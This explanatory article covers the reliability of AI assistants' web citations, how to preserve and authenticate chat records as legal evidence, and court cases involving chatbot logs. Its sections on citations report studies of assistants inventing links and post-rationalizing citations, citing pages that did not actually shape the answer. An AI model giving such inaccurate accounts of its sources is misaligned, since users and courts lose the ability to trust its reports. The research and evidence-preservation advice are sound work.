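The traveller's good record included a copy of the hotel page that the assistant cited, saved on the evening of the conversation. Most people would keep only the link. A link's value as evidence depends on how the assistant came to attach it and on what happens to the page afterwards.

### How an answer gets its links

AI assistants often answer without searching the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 questions to several models through their APIs. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, gpt-5.4-mini searched in only half of its 380 requests. Its other answers averaged over 1,300 characters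 and had no citations, so users who receive answers like these have no sources to save unless they ask for them.

When the model does search, it turns the question into shorter queries. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, may send several queries at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". The search engine returns pages, the system adds text from them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of about 43 web addresses per question, and ChatGPT cited roughly 13% of them.

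The pages an answer cites are not a full list of what shaped it. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and searched for a source supporting each one. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched only search results that the answer never cited. At least another 15% matched no page the researchers could find, and these claims were the least accurate.

A linked page may also have had no influence on the answer. Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Even a model given the right pages may answer from its training and cite whichever page looks closest. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It distinguishes a correct citation, where the page supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the page also influenced the statement.

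*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a small open model that was asked who played the Joker in a Batman film. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still available to it. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and about 3% did on a set based on other web pages. The test shows how easily matching words can change a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, and large commercial models may behave differently.

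A user can check whether a citation is correct by reading the cited page, but cannot tell from the conversation whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on that page for its answer. Faithfulness matters in a dispute over whether a mistake began with the page or with the model.

### How often the cited pages exist and support the answer

Early chatbots often made up references. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Web search has made this less common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 23,000 web addresses cited by ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted an address as invented if it did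 not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages, had never stored it. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode.

Rao and colleagues call these rates a lower bound, but a page would also count as invented if it was real and the archive had never visited it. Amani and colleagues found a lower rate, 1–2%, in ordinary conversations and in tests of newer models. Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share confirmed as broken fell below 1%.

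Much more often, a link opens a real page that does not support the sentence beside it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports on questions drawn from a set of 130. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with the others in between.

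The test was strict because it treated a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every earlier sentence that lacked its own. When the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews reached very different figures:

- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, searched for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, about two thirds of them on sport and entertainment. Of 98,020 claims in the resulting summaries, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.
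- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter*, asked 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

The health questions were longer and harder, and the two teams used different automatic checkers. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page the summary cited, which makes support easier to find. The health study is the better guide for advice. In one example, a summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages included that instruction.

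Chatbots have had similar trouble with news. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 31% of answers had a significant problem with sources, such as attributing a wrong claim to a broadcaster. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

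Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact rates will be out of date. Still, a user should expect a link to open and be on topic, but should not assume that it supports the answer. Even when the source does support the answer, the advice may be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported a health summary and how accurate the summary was by physicians' standards.

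### How sources affect what people believe

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people notice wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. Participants saw an answer to each question from an invented assistant called Theta, but were not told that it was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but could not search the web.

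The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With sources | With an explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But more than two thirds of participants still accepted a wrong answer that had sources, and they were more confident than people who saw wrong answers without sources.

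Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the studies of actual assistants suggest that theirs are less reliable.

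Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. A user should therefore save the whole explanation, even though an opponent could argue that a careful reader would have noticed a contradiction in it.

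### Why a link is a weak record

A link gives only a page's address, and the page's owner can change or remove it at any time. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) reported that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Of the pages that existed in 2023, 8% were gone by October of that year.

Web pages that stay online often change. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) compared web pages cited in scientific papers with archived copies from around the time of publication and found that the content had changed in more than three quarters of cases. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) found that half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the cited material.

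Gemini sends some of its links through a redirect service, and these links can expire, according to *What Drives AI Citations* (2026). An expired link's title still names the website but not the page. A page may also have changed before the assistant cited it. Many of the dead links that Rao and colleagues found had once led to real pages, which suggests to them that assistants sometimes search an out-of-date index. So even a copy saved within minutes of the answer shows what the user could have read, which may differ from the text the model received.

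In the invented refund example, the hotel's page read on 2 March, "Flexible rates: refund within 14 days of cancellation." On 9 March the hotel changed it to "Guests must request a refund when they cancel. We pay refunds within 14 days." On 12 March the hotel refused the traveller's claim, citing the page.

| Question in the dispute | What the link shows after 9 March | What a copy saved on 2 March shows |
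|---|---|---|
| What did the page say when the traveller cancelled? | Only the new wording | The old wording |
| Did the assistant misread it? | It appears to have misread a clear rule | It gave one possible reading of an unclear sentence |
| Has the hotel changed the page? | Nothing | That it changed after 2 March, though not on which day |
| Did the traveller read the page before cancelling? | Nothing | Nothing, without a note |

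Even if the traveller has the saved copy, the hotel could argue that neither version of the page matters, because the terms that apply are normally the ones in force when the guest booked. The traveller should therefore keep the booking confirmation.

If the traveller had saved nothing, the Wayback Machine might still have a useful copy, depending on when it archived the page. Copies from 20 February and 10 March with different wording would prove that the hotel changed the page, but not which version was online on 2 March.

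### How to save a source

In Agnoli and colleagues' study, AI Overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average, and few people would save them all. Saving the ones the decision depends on is enough.

1. **Open the link before acting.** If it does not open, save a screenshot of the error message and treat the answer as having no source.
2. **Find the passage.** Look for the sentence that supports the answer, and check that it covers the right country, date and type of customer. Read the paragraphs around it for exceptions. If the sentence is hard to find, ask the assistant to quote it, then search the page for those words, because the assistant may misquote.
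3. **Save a dated copy.** Print the page to a PDF with any collapsed sections open, and check that the passage is in the file. Write down the date, the time and the page's own address, copied from the browser after the page has loaded.
4. **Archive public pages.** Anyone can submit an address to the Wayback Machine, which stores a dated copy that neither the user nor the website's owner made. This will not work for pages behind a login, and some sites block it. Users should not submit a page that shows their name or booking number, because the copy is public.
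5. **Note whether you read it before acting.** The traveller's honest note would be: "Saved the hotel page at 20:45. Did not open it before cancelling at 20:31."

The last step is easy to skip, and the traveller may not enjoy writing it. But the file's date would show that they made the copy after cancelling, so claiming to have read the page first would be dishonest and risky.

### How a source can help or hurt a claim

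A visible source can make relying on an answer look more reasonable. An assistant that says "yes" and links to the hotel's own refund page appears to have checked with the business that sets the rule. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said that links made Theta's answers more credible. A claimant could use this finding to argue that the assistant's maker adds links partly so that people will trust its answers, and should expect that they will.

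The company can argue that the link gave the user an easy way to check. Northern Rock lost to a similar argument, since it could have found the correct terms in its own file in moments. Air Canada made the same kind of argument about its linked page and failed, but the airline was responsible for both the page and the chatbot. A general assistant usually links to somebody else's page, so its maker can say the assistant directed the user to the proper authority.

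A claimant could use the experiment as a partial reply, since most participants never opened a link and a company could foresee that its users won't either. But common behaviour is not always reasonable. A court would probably expect more checking before someone gave up a €480 booking than before they answered a quiz question. It might also ask whether the link led straight to the relevant passage or to a long document, and whether anything in the answer gave the user a reason to doubt it.

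The facts about the particular page may matter more than these general arguments. If the link was dead or invented, the user could not have reached the correct information by clicking it, and a dated screenshot of the error would help prove that. But a user who saw the error and acted anyway will look careless. Someone who saved the page before acting but did not read it also has a problem, because the file proves that they had the correct rule.

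Because the hotel changed its wording on 9 March, anyone who follows the link now will find a clear rule and conclude that the traveller could have avoided the loss by clicking. The copy from 2 March shows that the traveller would have found the old, unclear sentence, which might well have reassured them.

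## Proving when a record was made and that it is unaltered

The copies the traveller saved on 2 March would settle most questions in the dispute if the hotel accepted them as genuine. But because the traveller made those copies and has held them ever since, the hotel could suggest that some of the wording was written after it refused the refund on 12 March.

That suggestion would be hard to dismiss, because forging a chat takes almost no skill. Desktop browsers have developer tools that let a user change a page's text before taking a screenshot. Anyone can edit a copied conversation or an exported data file in a text editor, and set the computer's clock back before saving it. Even a shared link, which the provider hosts, may show whatever is on the provider's server when someone opens it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *VCT* that providers alone control how they store and display past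 conversations, so outsiders have no reliable way to check the provider's copy either.

### What courts ask for

Authentication means showing a court that an item of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to those rules, testimony from a witness with knowledge meets this standard. If the traveller testified that they had this conversation on 2 March and saved it that evening, the jury would probably get to see the transcript.

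Rule 902 lists items that a party can offer without calling a witness to authenticate them. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic system produced a record and that the system works accurately. An engineer at the provider could do this for the server copy. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that data is a true copy of what was on a device. A forensic examiner who copies a phone usually proves this by checking that the original and the copy have the same hash, a short code that changes if the data changes at all.

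With these methods, an examiner can show that a file was on the traveller's phone, and perhaps when it arrived, but not that the assistant wrote the words in it. The provider's records are better evidence of what the assistant wrote, if they still exist and the traveller can get them through discovery. Xing and colleagues observe that courts currently depend on seized devices, later admissions, and the assumption that nobody has tampered with the platform's logs.

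An admission by the other side is often the easiest way to prove that a record is genuine. Once an Air Canada employee had conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, the airline could hardly claim that Jake Moffatt's screenshot of them was fake.

In England and Wales, Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules treats a party as admitting that a document the other side has disclosed is authentic, unless that party serves a notice requiring proof at trial. The rule does not apply to small claims, which would normally include a dispute over €480. In those cases, a judge can decide informally how far to trust a screenshot.

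American courts also expect more than a general claim that screenshots are easy to fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to forge a text message. The appeal court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge overturned the judgment for the lawyer's side.

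### American proposals on AI evidence

The committee has drafted two new rules about AI. Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. The party would have to show that the output was reliable, and would usually need an expert to do so. The committee published a first version in August 2025, rewrote it after mixed comments, and decided on 7 May 2026 to consult technology experts before publishing the new version.

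In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. This is a little too strong, since the committee is still redrafting it. But Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away.

Rule 707 should matter little to people who complain about bad advice. It is aimed at parties who want the court to believe an AI system's conclusion, whereas the traveller only wants to prove what the assistant told them. Bellin proposes instead to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true, so the extended rule would cover a police officer's testimony that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. It should not cover an answer that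 a claimant offers to show that the assistant gave it, and that the claimant may be arguing was false.

Draft Rule 901(c) bears more directly on advice records. A party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee's draft note warns that testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the traveller, would ordinarily no longer be enough at that stage. The draft covers text as well as images, audio and video, but not transcripts altered by hand, which are easier to forge.

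The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). That figure is weak evidence about edited chat logs, which people can make without AI. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The low bar in Rule 901(a) will therefore probably remain for some years.

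A jury may not believe a transcript even after the court admits it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article arguing that the federal rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Plain text gives jurors even fewer clues than video does, since a forged sentence looks exactly like a real one.

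### Hashes, chains and trees

Mathematical checks can detect changes to a record regardless of how it looks. SHA-256, a common way of computing a hash, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

A hash chain seals a conversation one exchange (a question and its answer) at a time. When the program computes the code for an exchange, it includes the code of the previous one. Suppose the traveller asked two more questions that evening, about how to cancel online and which documents to keep. This table uses names of trees in place of the 64-character codes.

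| Exchange | What the program hashes | Code on 2 March | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14, the refund | A row of zeros, the question, and the answer with "14 days" | OAK | ELM |
| 20:19, how to cancel | The code for 20:14, the question and the answer | PINE | ASH |
| 20:33, what to keep | The code for 20:19, the question and the answer | BIRCH | YEW |

A guest who asked for the money five weeks after cancelling would have a reason to change "14 days" to "40 days". The code for that exchange then becomes ELM, but the record of the next exchange still contains the old code, OAK, so anyone who recalculates the codes will find a mismatch. The guest can repair the chain by replacing OAK with ELM and recalculating the later codes, which turns PINE into ASH and BIRCH into YEW. The altered file is consistent, but it ends in YEW, and anyone who recorded BIRCH on 2 March can tell that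 the record has changed.

If the traveller is the only person who recorded BIRCH, the chain proves nothing, because they could have replaced that code too.

A user with many conversations also needs a way to prove one of them without handing over the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible. With 1,024 conversations, the program starts with one code for each, then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 codes. Each repetition halves the number again, so after ten rounds in total a single code remains, called the root.

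To prove that the refund conversation is one of the 1,024, the traveller hands over the conversation and ten codes, one from each round. The checker hashes the conversation, joins the result to the first code, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other nine codes. The final result should match the root. The ten codes total 320 bytes and contain none of the text of the other 1,023 conversations. With a plain chain, the checker might have to work through hundreds of conversations. Doubling the number of conversations in the tree adds only one code to the proof.

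### Signatures and timestamps

Someone other than the traveller has to vouch for the final code, which they can do with a digital signature. The signer signs the code with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the linked public key. If the provider had signed BIRCH, the traveller could not pass off the altered chain, because they could not produce the provider's signature on YEW. The traveller's own signature would add little, because they could sign YEW too.

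An independent timestamp comes from a service with no stake in the conversation. The user sends the service only the hash, so it never sees the text. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a timestamp from an officially approved service carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed.

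Timestamping is the most useful tool for most users because it doesn't need the provider's cooperation. It shows that a file existed by a certain time, though not who wrote it. If the traveller had timestamped the transcript at 20:50 on 2 March, the hotel could still call it a forgery, but it would have to explain why someone would forge a chat ten days before there was anything to dispute.

The user must keep the exact file that they timestamped. Opening a PDF and saving it again can change its hash even if every word stays the same, so it is safer to work from a duplicate.

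A simpler method is to email the transcript and the saved page to a friend or an adviser the same evening. This puts a dated copy on a server the user does not control. It is weaker evidence than a timestamp from an approved service, but a judge hearing a small claim will understand it without an expert.

### A design for whole accounts

Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) combines these techniques to cover everything in a user's account. Xing and colleagues designed it assuming that either side might cheat. A user might invent an answer or deny having asked a question, and a provider might alter, delete or withhold something.

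The design has three layers. The bottom layer adds each exchange to a chain, as in the refund example. The hash covers the question, the answer, any files, the time and the model's settings, including its identifier. A sealed record may therefore identify the model more precisely than the on-screen label does.

The middle layer handles the branches that form when a user edits a question or retries an answer. Each branch has its own chain, and nothing overwrites the old branch. A Merkle tree then combines the last code of every branch into one code for the conversation. If the traveller had first got a no and retried until they got a yes, the sealed account would include both answers.

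At the top, another Merkle tree combines all the conversations into one code for the account, which both the provider and the user sign after every change. The server sends the new exchange, the new account code and a proof that connects the new code to the old one. The user's device checks the proof against the last account code it accepted, and signs only if everything matches. The device need not store the old conversations, because the signed account code is enough to check them later.

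A dishonest provider could show a user's phone and laptop different histories, so the devices compare their signed account codes directly over an encrypted connection. If both devices are up to date and their codes differ, the user has two conflicting statements that the provider cannot deny signing.

When a user deletes a conversation, the provider removes or hides the text. The system then replaces the conversation's code with a new one, computed from the old code, the time of deletion and a marker meaning "deleted". Nobody can read the conversation from these codes, but a user who had saved a complete copy with its metadata could still prove that it had been in the account. An opponent could also learn when the user deleted it, which could matter if the user already had a duty to preserve evidence. People who delete a chat about their health may not expect these traces to remain.

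Shared excerpts need the most caution as evidence. The user picks some exchanges, and the system checks that they belong to the signed account and builds a separate chain from them, which both sides sign. The recipient can detect any later change to that selection, even if the user deletes the original conversation. But the new chain has no link to the exchanges the user left out. The traveller could share the yes without the earlier no, and the recipient would have a valid excerpt with no sign that anything was missing. Each question and answer stay together as a unit, so nobody could crop a warning out of an answer. An opponent who suspects a selective excerpt would need the rest of the account from the user or the provider.

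Xing and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on a laptop, repeating each measurement 50 times:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Adding, branching or deleting, with at most one existing conversation | About 0.3 milliseconds |
| Adding, branching or deleting, with 100 conversations | About 7 milliseconds |
| Merging changes from several devices, with 100 conversations | About 18.5 milliseconds |
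| Sealing 20 exchanges for sharing | About 0.15 milliseconds |
| Checking those 20 exchanges | About 0.24 milliseconds |

The security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text. In the prototype's tests, the checks caught altered or missing exchanges and swapped signatures. The timings exclude the network, permanent storage and the model itself, so they don't predict how a service with a billion users would perform. The time also rose with the number of conversations, partly because the prototype recalculated more than the design requires, and the largest test account had only 100 conversations. Still, an assistant usually takes seconds to answer, so users would not notice a few extra milliseconds.

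Getting providers to cooperate is harder. A provider would have to sign every change to every account, publish its public key, keep a history of the signed account codes, and build the checks into its apps. Users would have to keep a secret key safe and copy it to each new device, for instance by scanning a QR code. The design does not cover what happens when a user loses a key or a thief copies it.

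Xing and colleagues wrote that existing platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model generated, when, and in what context. VCT remains a prototype, and no provider is known to have adopted it or a similar scheme.

Signing an assistant's answers would make it much harder for the provider to dispute a harmful answer in court, but it would also protect the provider from invented answers. The provider could get much of the benefit by signing and dating each file when a user exports it. The provider could still alter a conversation before the export, but it usually has no reason to do that when the user's dispute is with a hotel or an employer.

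### Assistants that act as well as advise

Some assistants can now send emails, change files and run programs. If the traveller's assistant had cancelled the booking itself, a transcript of the advice would leave out the most important event. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of every action an AI agent takes on their own computer.

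Zhang argues that the EU AI Act's logging rules assume a central provider keeps the logs, but someone who runs an agent at home has no such provider.

Before an agent can change anything, it has to submit the action to Zhang's software, PunkGo, which checks that the user has allowed that kind of action on that target. PunkGo can hold risky actions until a person approves them. It records each action in a Merkle tree, with the time and the name of the agent. In Zhang's tests, the median time per action was less than 1.3 milliseconds. With 10,000 entries in the log, the proof for a single entry was 448 bytes.

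For the traveller, such a log could show that the agent submitted the cancellation at 20:31 and whether the traveller approved it first. It would not show that the hotel received the cancellation, so the hotel's confirmation email would still matter.

PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the person who controls the computer. Someone with full administrator rights can stop the program, rewrite the stored entries and rebuild the tree. In a dispute, that person is usually the one offering the log as evidence. Zhang leaves this problem for future work, suggesting secure hardware and copies of the root held elsewhere as remedies. Until then, a user could send the root to an independent timestamping service every evening, so that any later rewriting would produce a root that did not match the timestamped one.

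### What a perfect seal leaves unproved

If the traveller had everything described here, including the provider's signature and an independent timestamp, the hotel would have to accept that the assistant wrote "14 days" at 20:14 on 2 March. But the signatures would not show who typed the question, because anyone with access to the traveller's unlocked phone could have done so.

Proving that a record is unaltered does not show that the advice in it was good. Xing and colleagues separate checking that an exchange took place from checking that its reasoning is sound, and VCT does only the first. It would verify a record recommending a dangerous dose of medicine as readily as one recommending a safe dose. American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate for computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is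 unreliable". A long code and two valid signatures might still impress a jury more than they should, so a lawyer may need to explain that they verify only the wording and the date.

The traveller would also have to prove that they cancelled because of the answer. A timestamp on their 20:40 note would help, though a reason written down that day could still be false.

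## How courts have treated chat logs

Even an undisputed transcript could help the hotel, because it includes everything the traveller typed. In a lawsuit or prosecution, a court may have to decide whether the other side can obtain a chat log, whether a legal protection lets its owner withhold it, and what it proves. A log without legal protection can still be hard to obtain, and it may prove little once obtained.

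In the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. They searched public records and local news, and they note that police and litigants do not have to present all the evidence they collect. The true number is therefore probably higher. The 12 cases also don't reliably show how often logs hurt the people who wrote them, because local papers are more likely to report a confession than a chat that settled a billing dispute.

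### How the other side gets a log

Many of the transcripts in the Post's cases came from the user's own phone or computer, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. American police generally need a warrant to search a phone if the owner refuses. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that most people agree to the search.

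In September 2025, Ryan Schaefer, a student in Springfield, Missouri, agreed to let police search his phone because they suspected him of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park the month before. They found that at about 3:47 on the morning of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in if he had smashed up several cars, and later whether anyone could know it was him. They arrested him because of those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation.

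In a civil case, an opponent can demand the log from the user through discovery. A teenage boy, named in court papers only as R.K.C., sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put some in the public record. Judges can refuse demands that go too far, but a user who brings a claim about their own health or finances should expect an opponent to ask for related chats.

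Chat logs can also come from the provider. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify an unknown user from their prompts.

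OpenAI also reports some users itself. Its software scans conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers alert the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had spent months telling ChatGPT how he would attack his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In another case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him.

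### The Stored Communications Act

Private litigants find it harder than the police to get messages from a provider. The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law of 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents except in listed situations, such as when the user consents, when the government has a search warrant, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Courts have generally held that a private litigant's subpoena is not one of these exceptions. Someone who wants an opponent's old emails therefore usually has to demand them from the opponent, not from Google. Private litigants can subpoena account details such as a subscriber's name, which have less protection.

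Courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with an assistant. Congress had in mind email and companies that stored or processed data for customers. A provider can argue that an assistant processes text for the public in much the same way. But this part of the Act protects contents only if the provider has no authority to use them for anything but storage and processing, and providers of consumer assistants commonly use conversations for training. An opponent could also argue that the provider is the recipient of the user's messages, because its software answers them, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.

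If the Act does apply, it only restricts getting chats from the provider. A judge can still order users to export their own chats and hand them over. The Act also doesn't prevent users from getting their own records, since they can consent to the disclosure.

A dispute between other people can also affect which records a provider keeps. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

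### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and he later shared the reports with them. A grand jury indicted him in October 2025 on charges that included defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home in early November and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

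In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Heppner's lawyers claimed that the documents were confidential legal material, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled. Judge Jed Rakoff sided with the prosecutors on 10 February and published his reasons a week later.

Attorney-client privilege requires that a communication be between client and lawyer, be confidential, and be made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these three requirements, and perhaps all three.

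Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough on its own to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into an assistant is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. He also quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.

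He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected what users typed and what Claude answered, trained Claude on it, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. It could do so in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena.

Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But since he had done so on his own initiative, Rakoff thought he had to show that he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. When the prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That reply shows Claude's usual disclaimer, but not whether Heppner received it. The 31 documents might have shown whether he did, but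 the prosecutors had promised not to look at them.

Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner, because giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had given up the privilege in that information. This could affect many people who show an assistant a letter from their lawyer, as Graciela Dela Torre did in the Nippon Life dispute.

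Heppner also claimed work product, the protection for material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected the claim because the appeals court above him had repeatedly described the doctrine's purpose as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and conceded that these did not reflect their strategy at the time, though the documents affected it later. In 2021, another judge in the same district had held that a litigant's own material could qualify without a lawyer's direction. That decision did not bind Rakoff, and he disagreed with it.

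Heppner also relied on a rule of criminal procedure that exempts documents made by the defendant from what a defendant must give prosecutors. The rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant that Heppner's lawyers did not challenge. He might have had a better argument if prosecutors had asked him for the documents.

Heppner was convicted in May 2026 on charges including securities fraud and wire fraud. It is unclear how much the Claude documents contributed to the convictions. Some American lawyers had already begun telling clients not to confide in chatbots about legal trouble, according to a Reuters report reproduced in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

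### Does the ruling go too far?

The finding that Claude is not a lawyer is hard to dispute, but other parts of the ruling have drawn more criticism. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), a law firm's commentary on privilege, called the court's refusal to grant work-product protection surprising. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which, as written, includes what litigants prepare for themselves.

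The fullest reply to *Heppner* came from Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* She explained that some courts had protected only what lawyers prepared until 1970, when the drafters amended the rule to cover what the parties prepared themselves. She also rejected the idea that people give up all privacy when their words pass through a company's computers. Nearly all electronic communication does, and she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. Courts have held that email users can reasonably expect privacy even though a company stores their messages.

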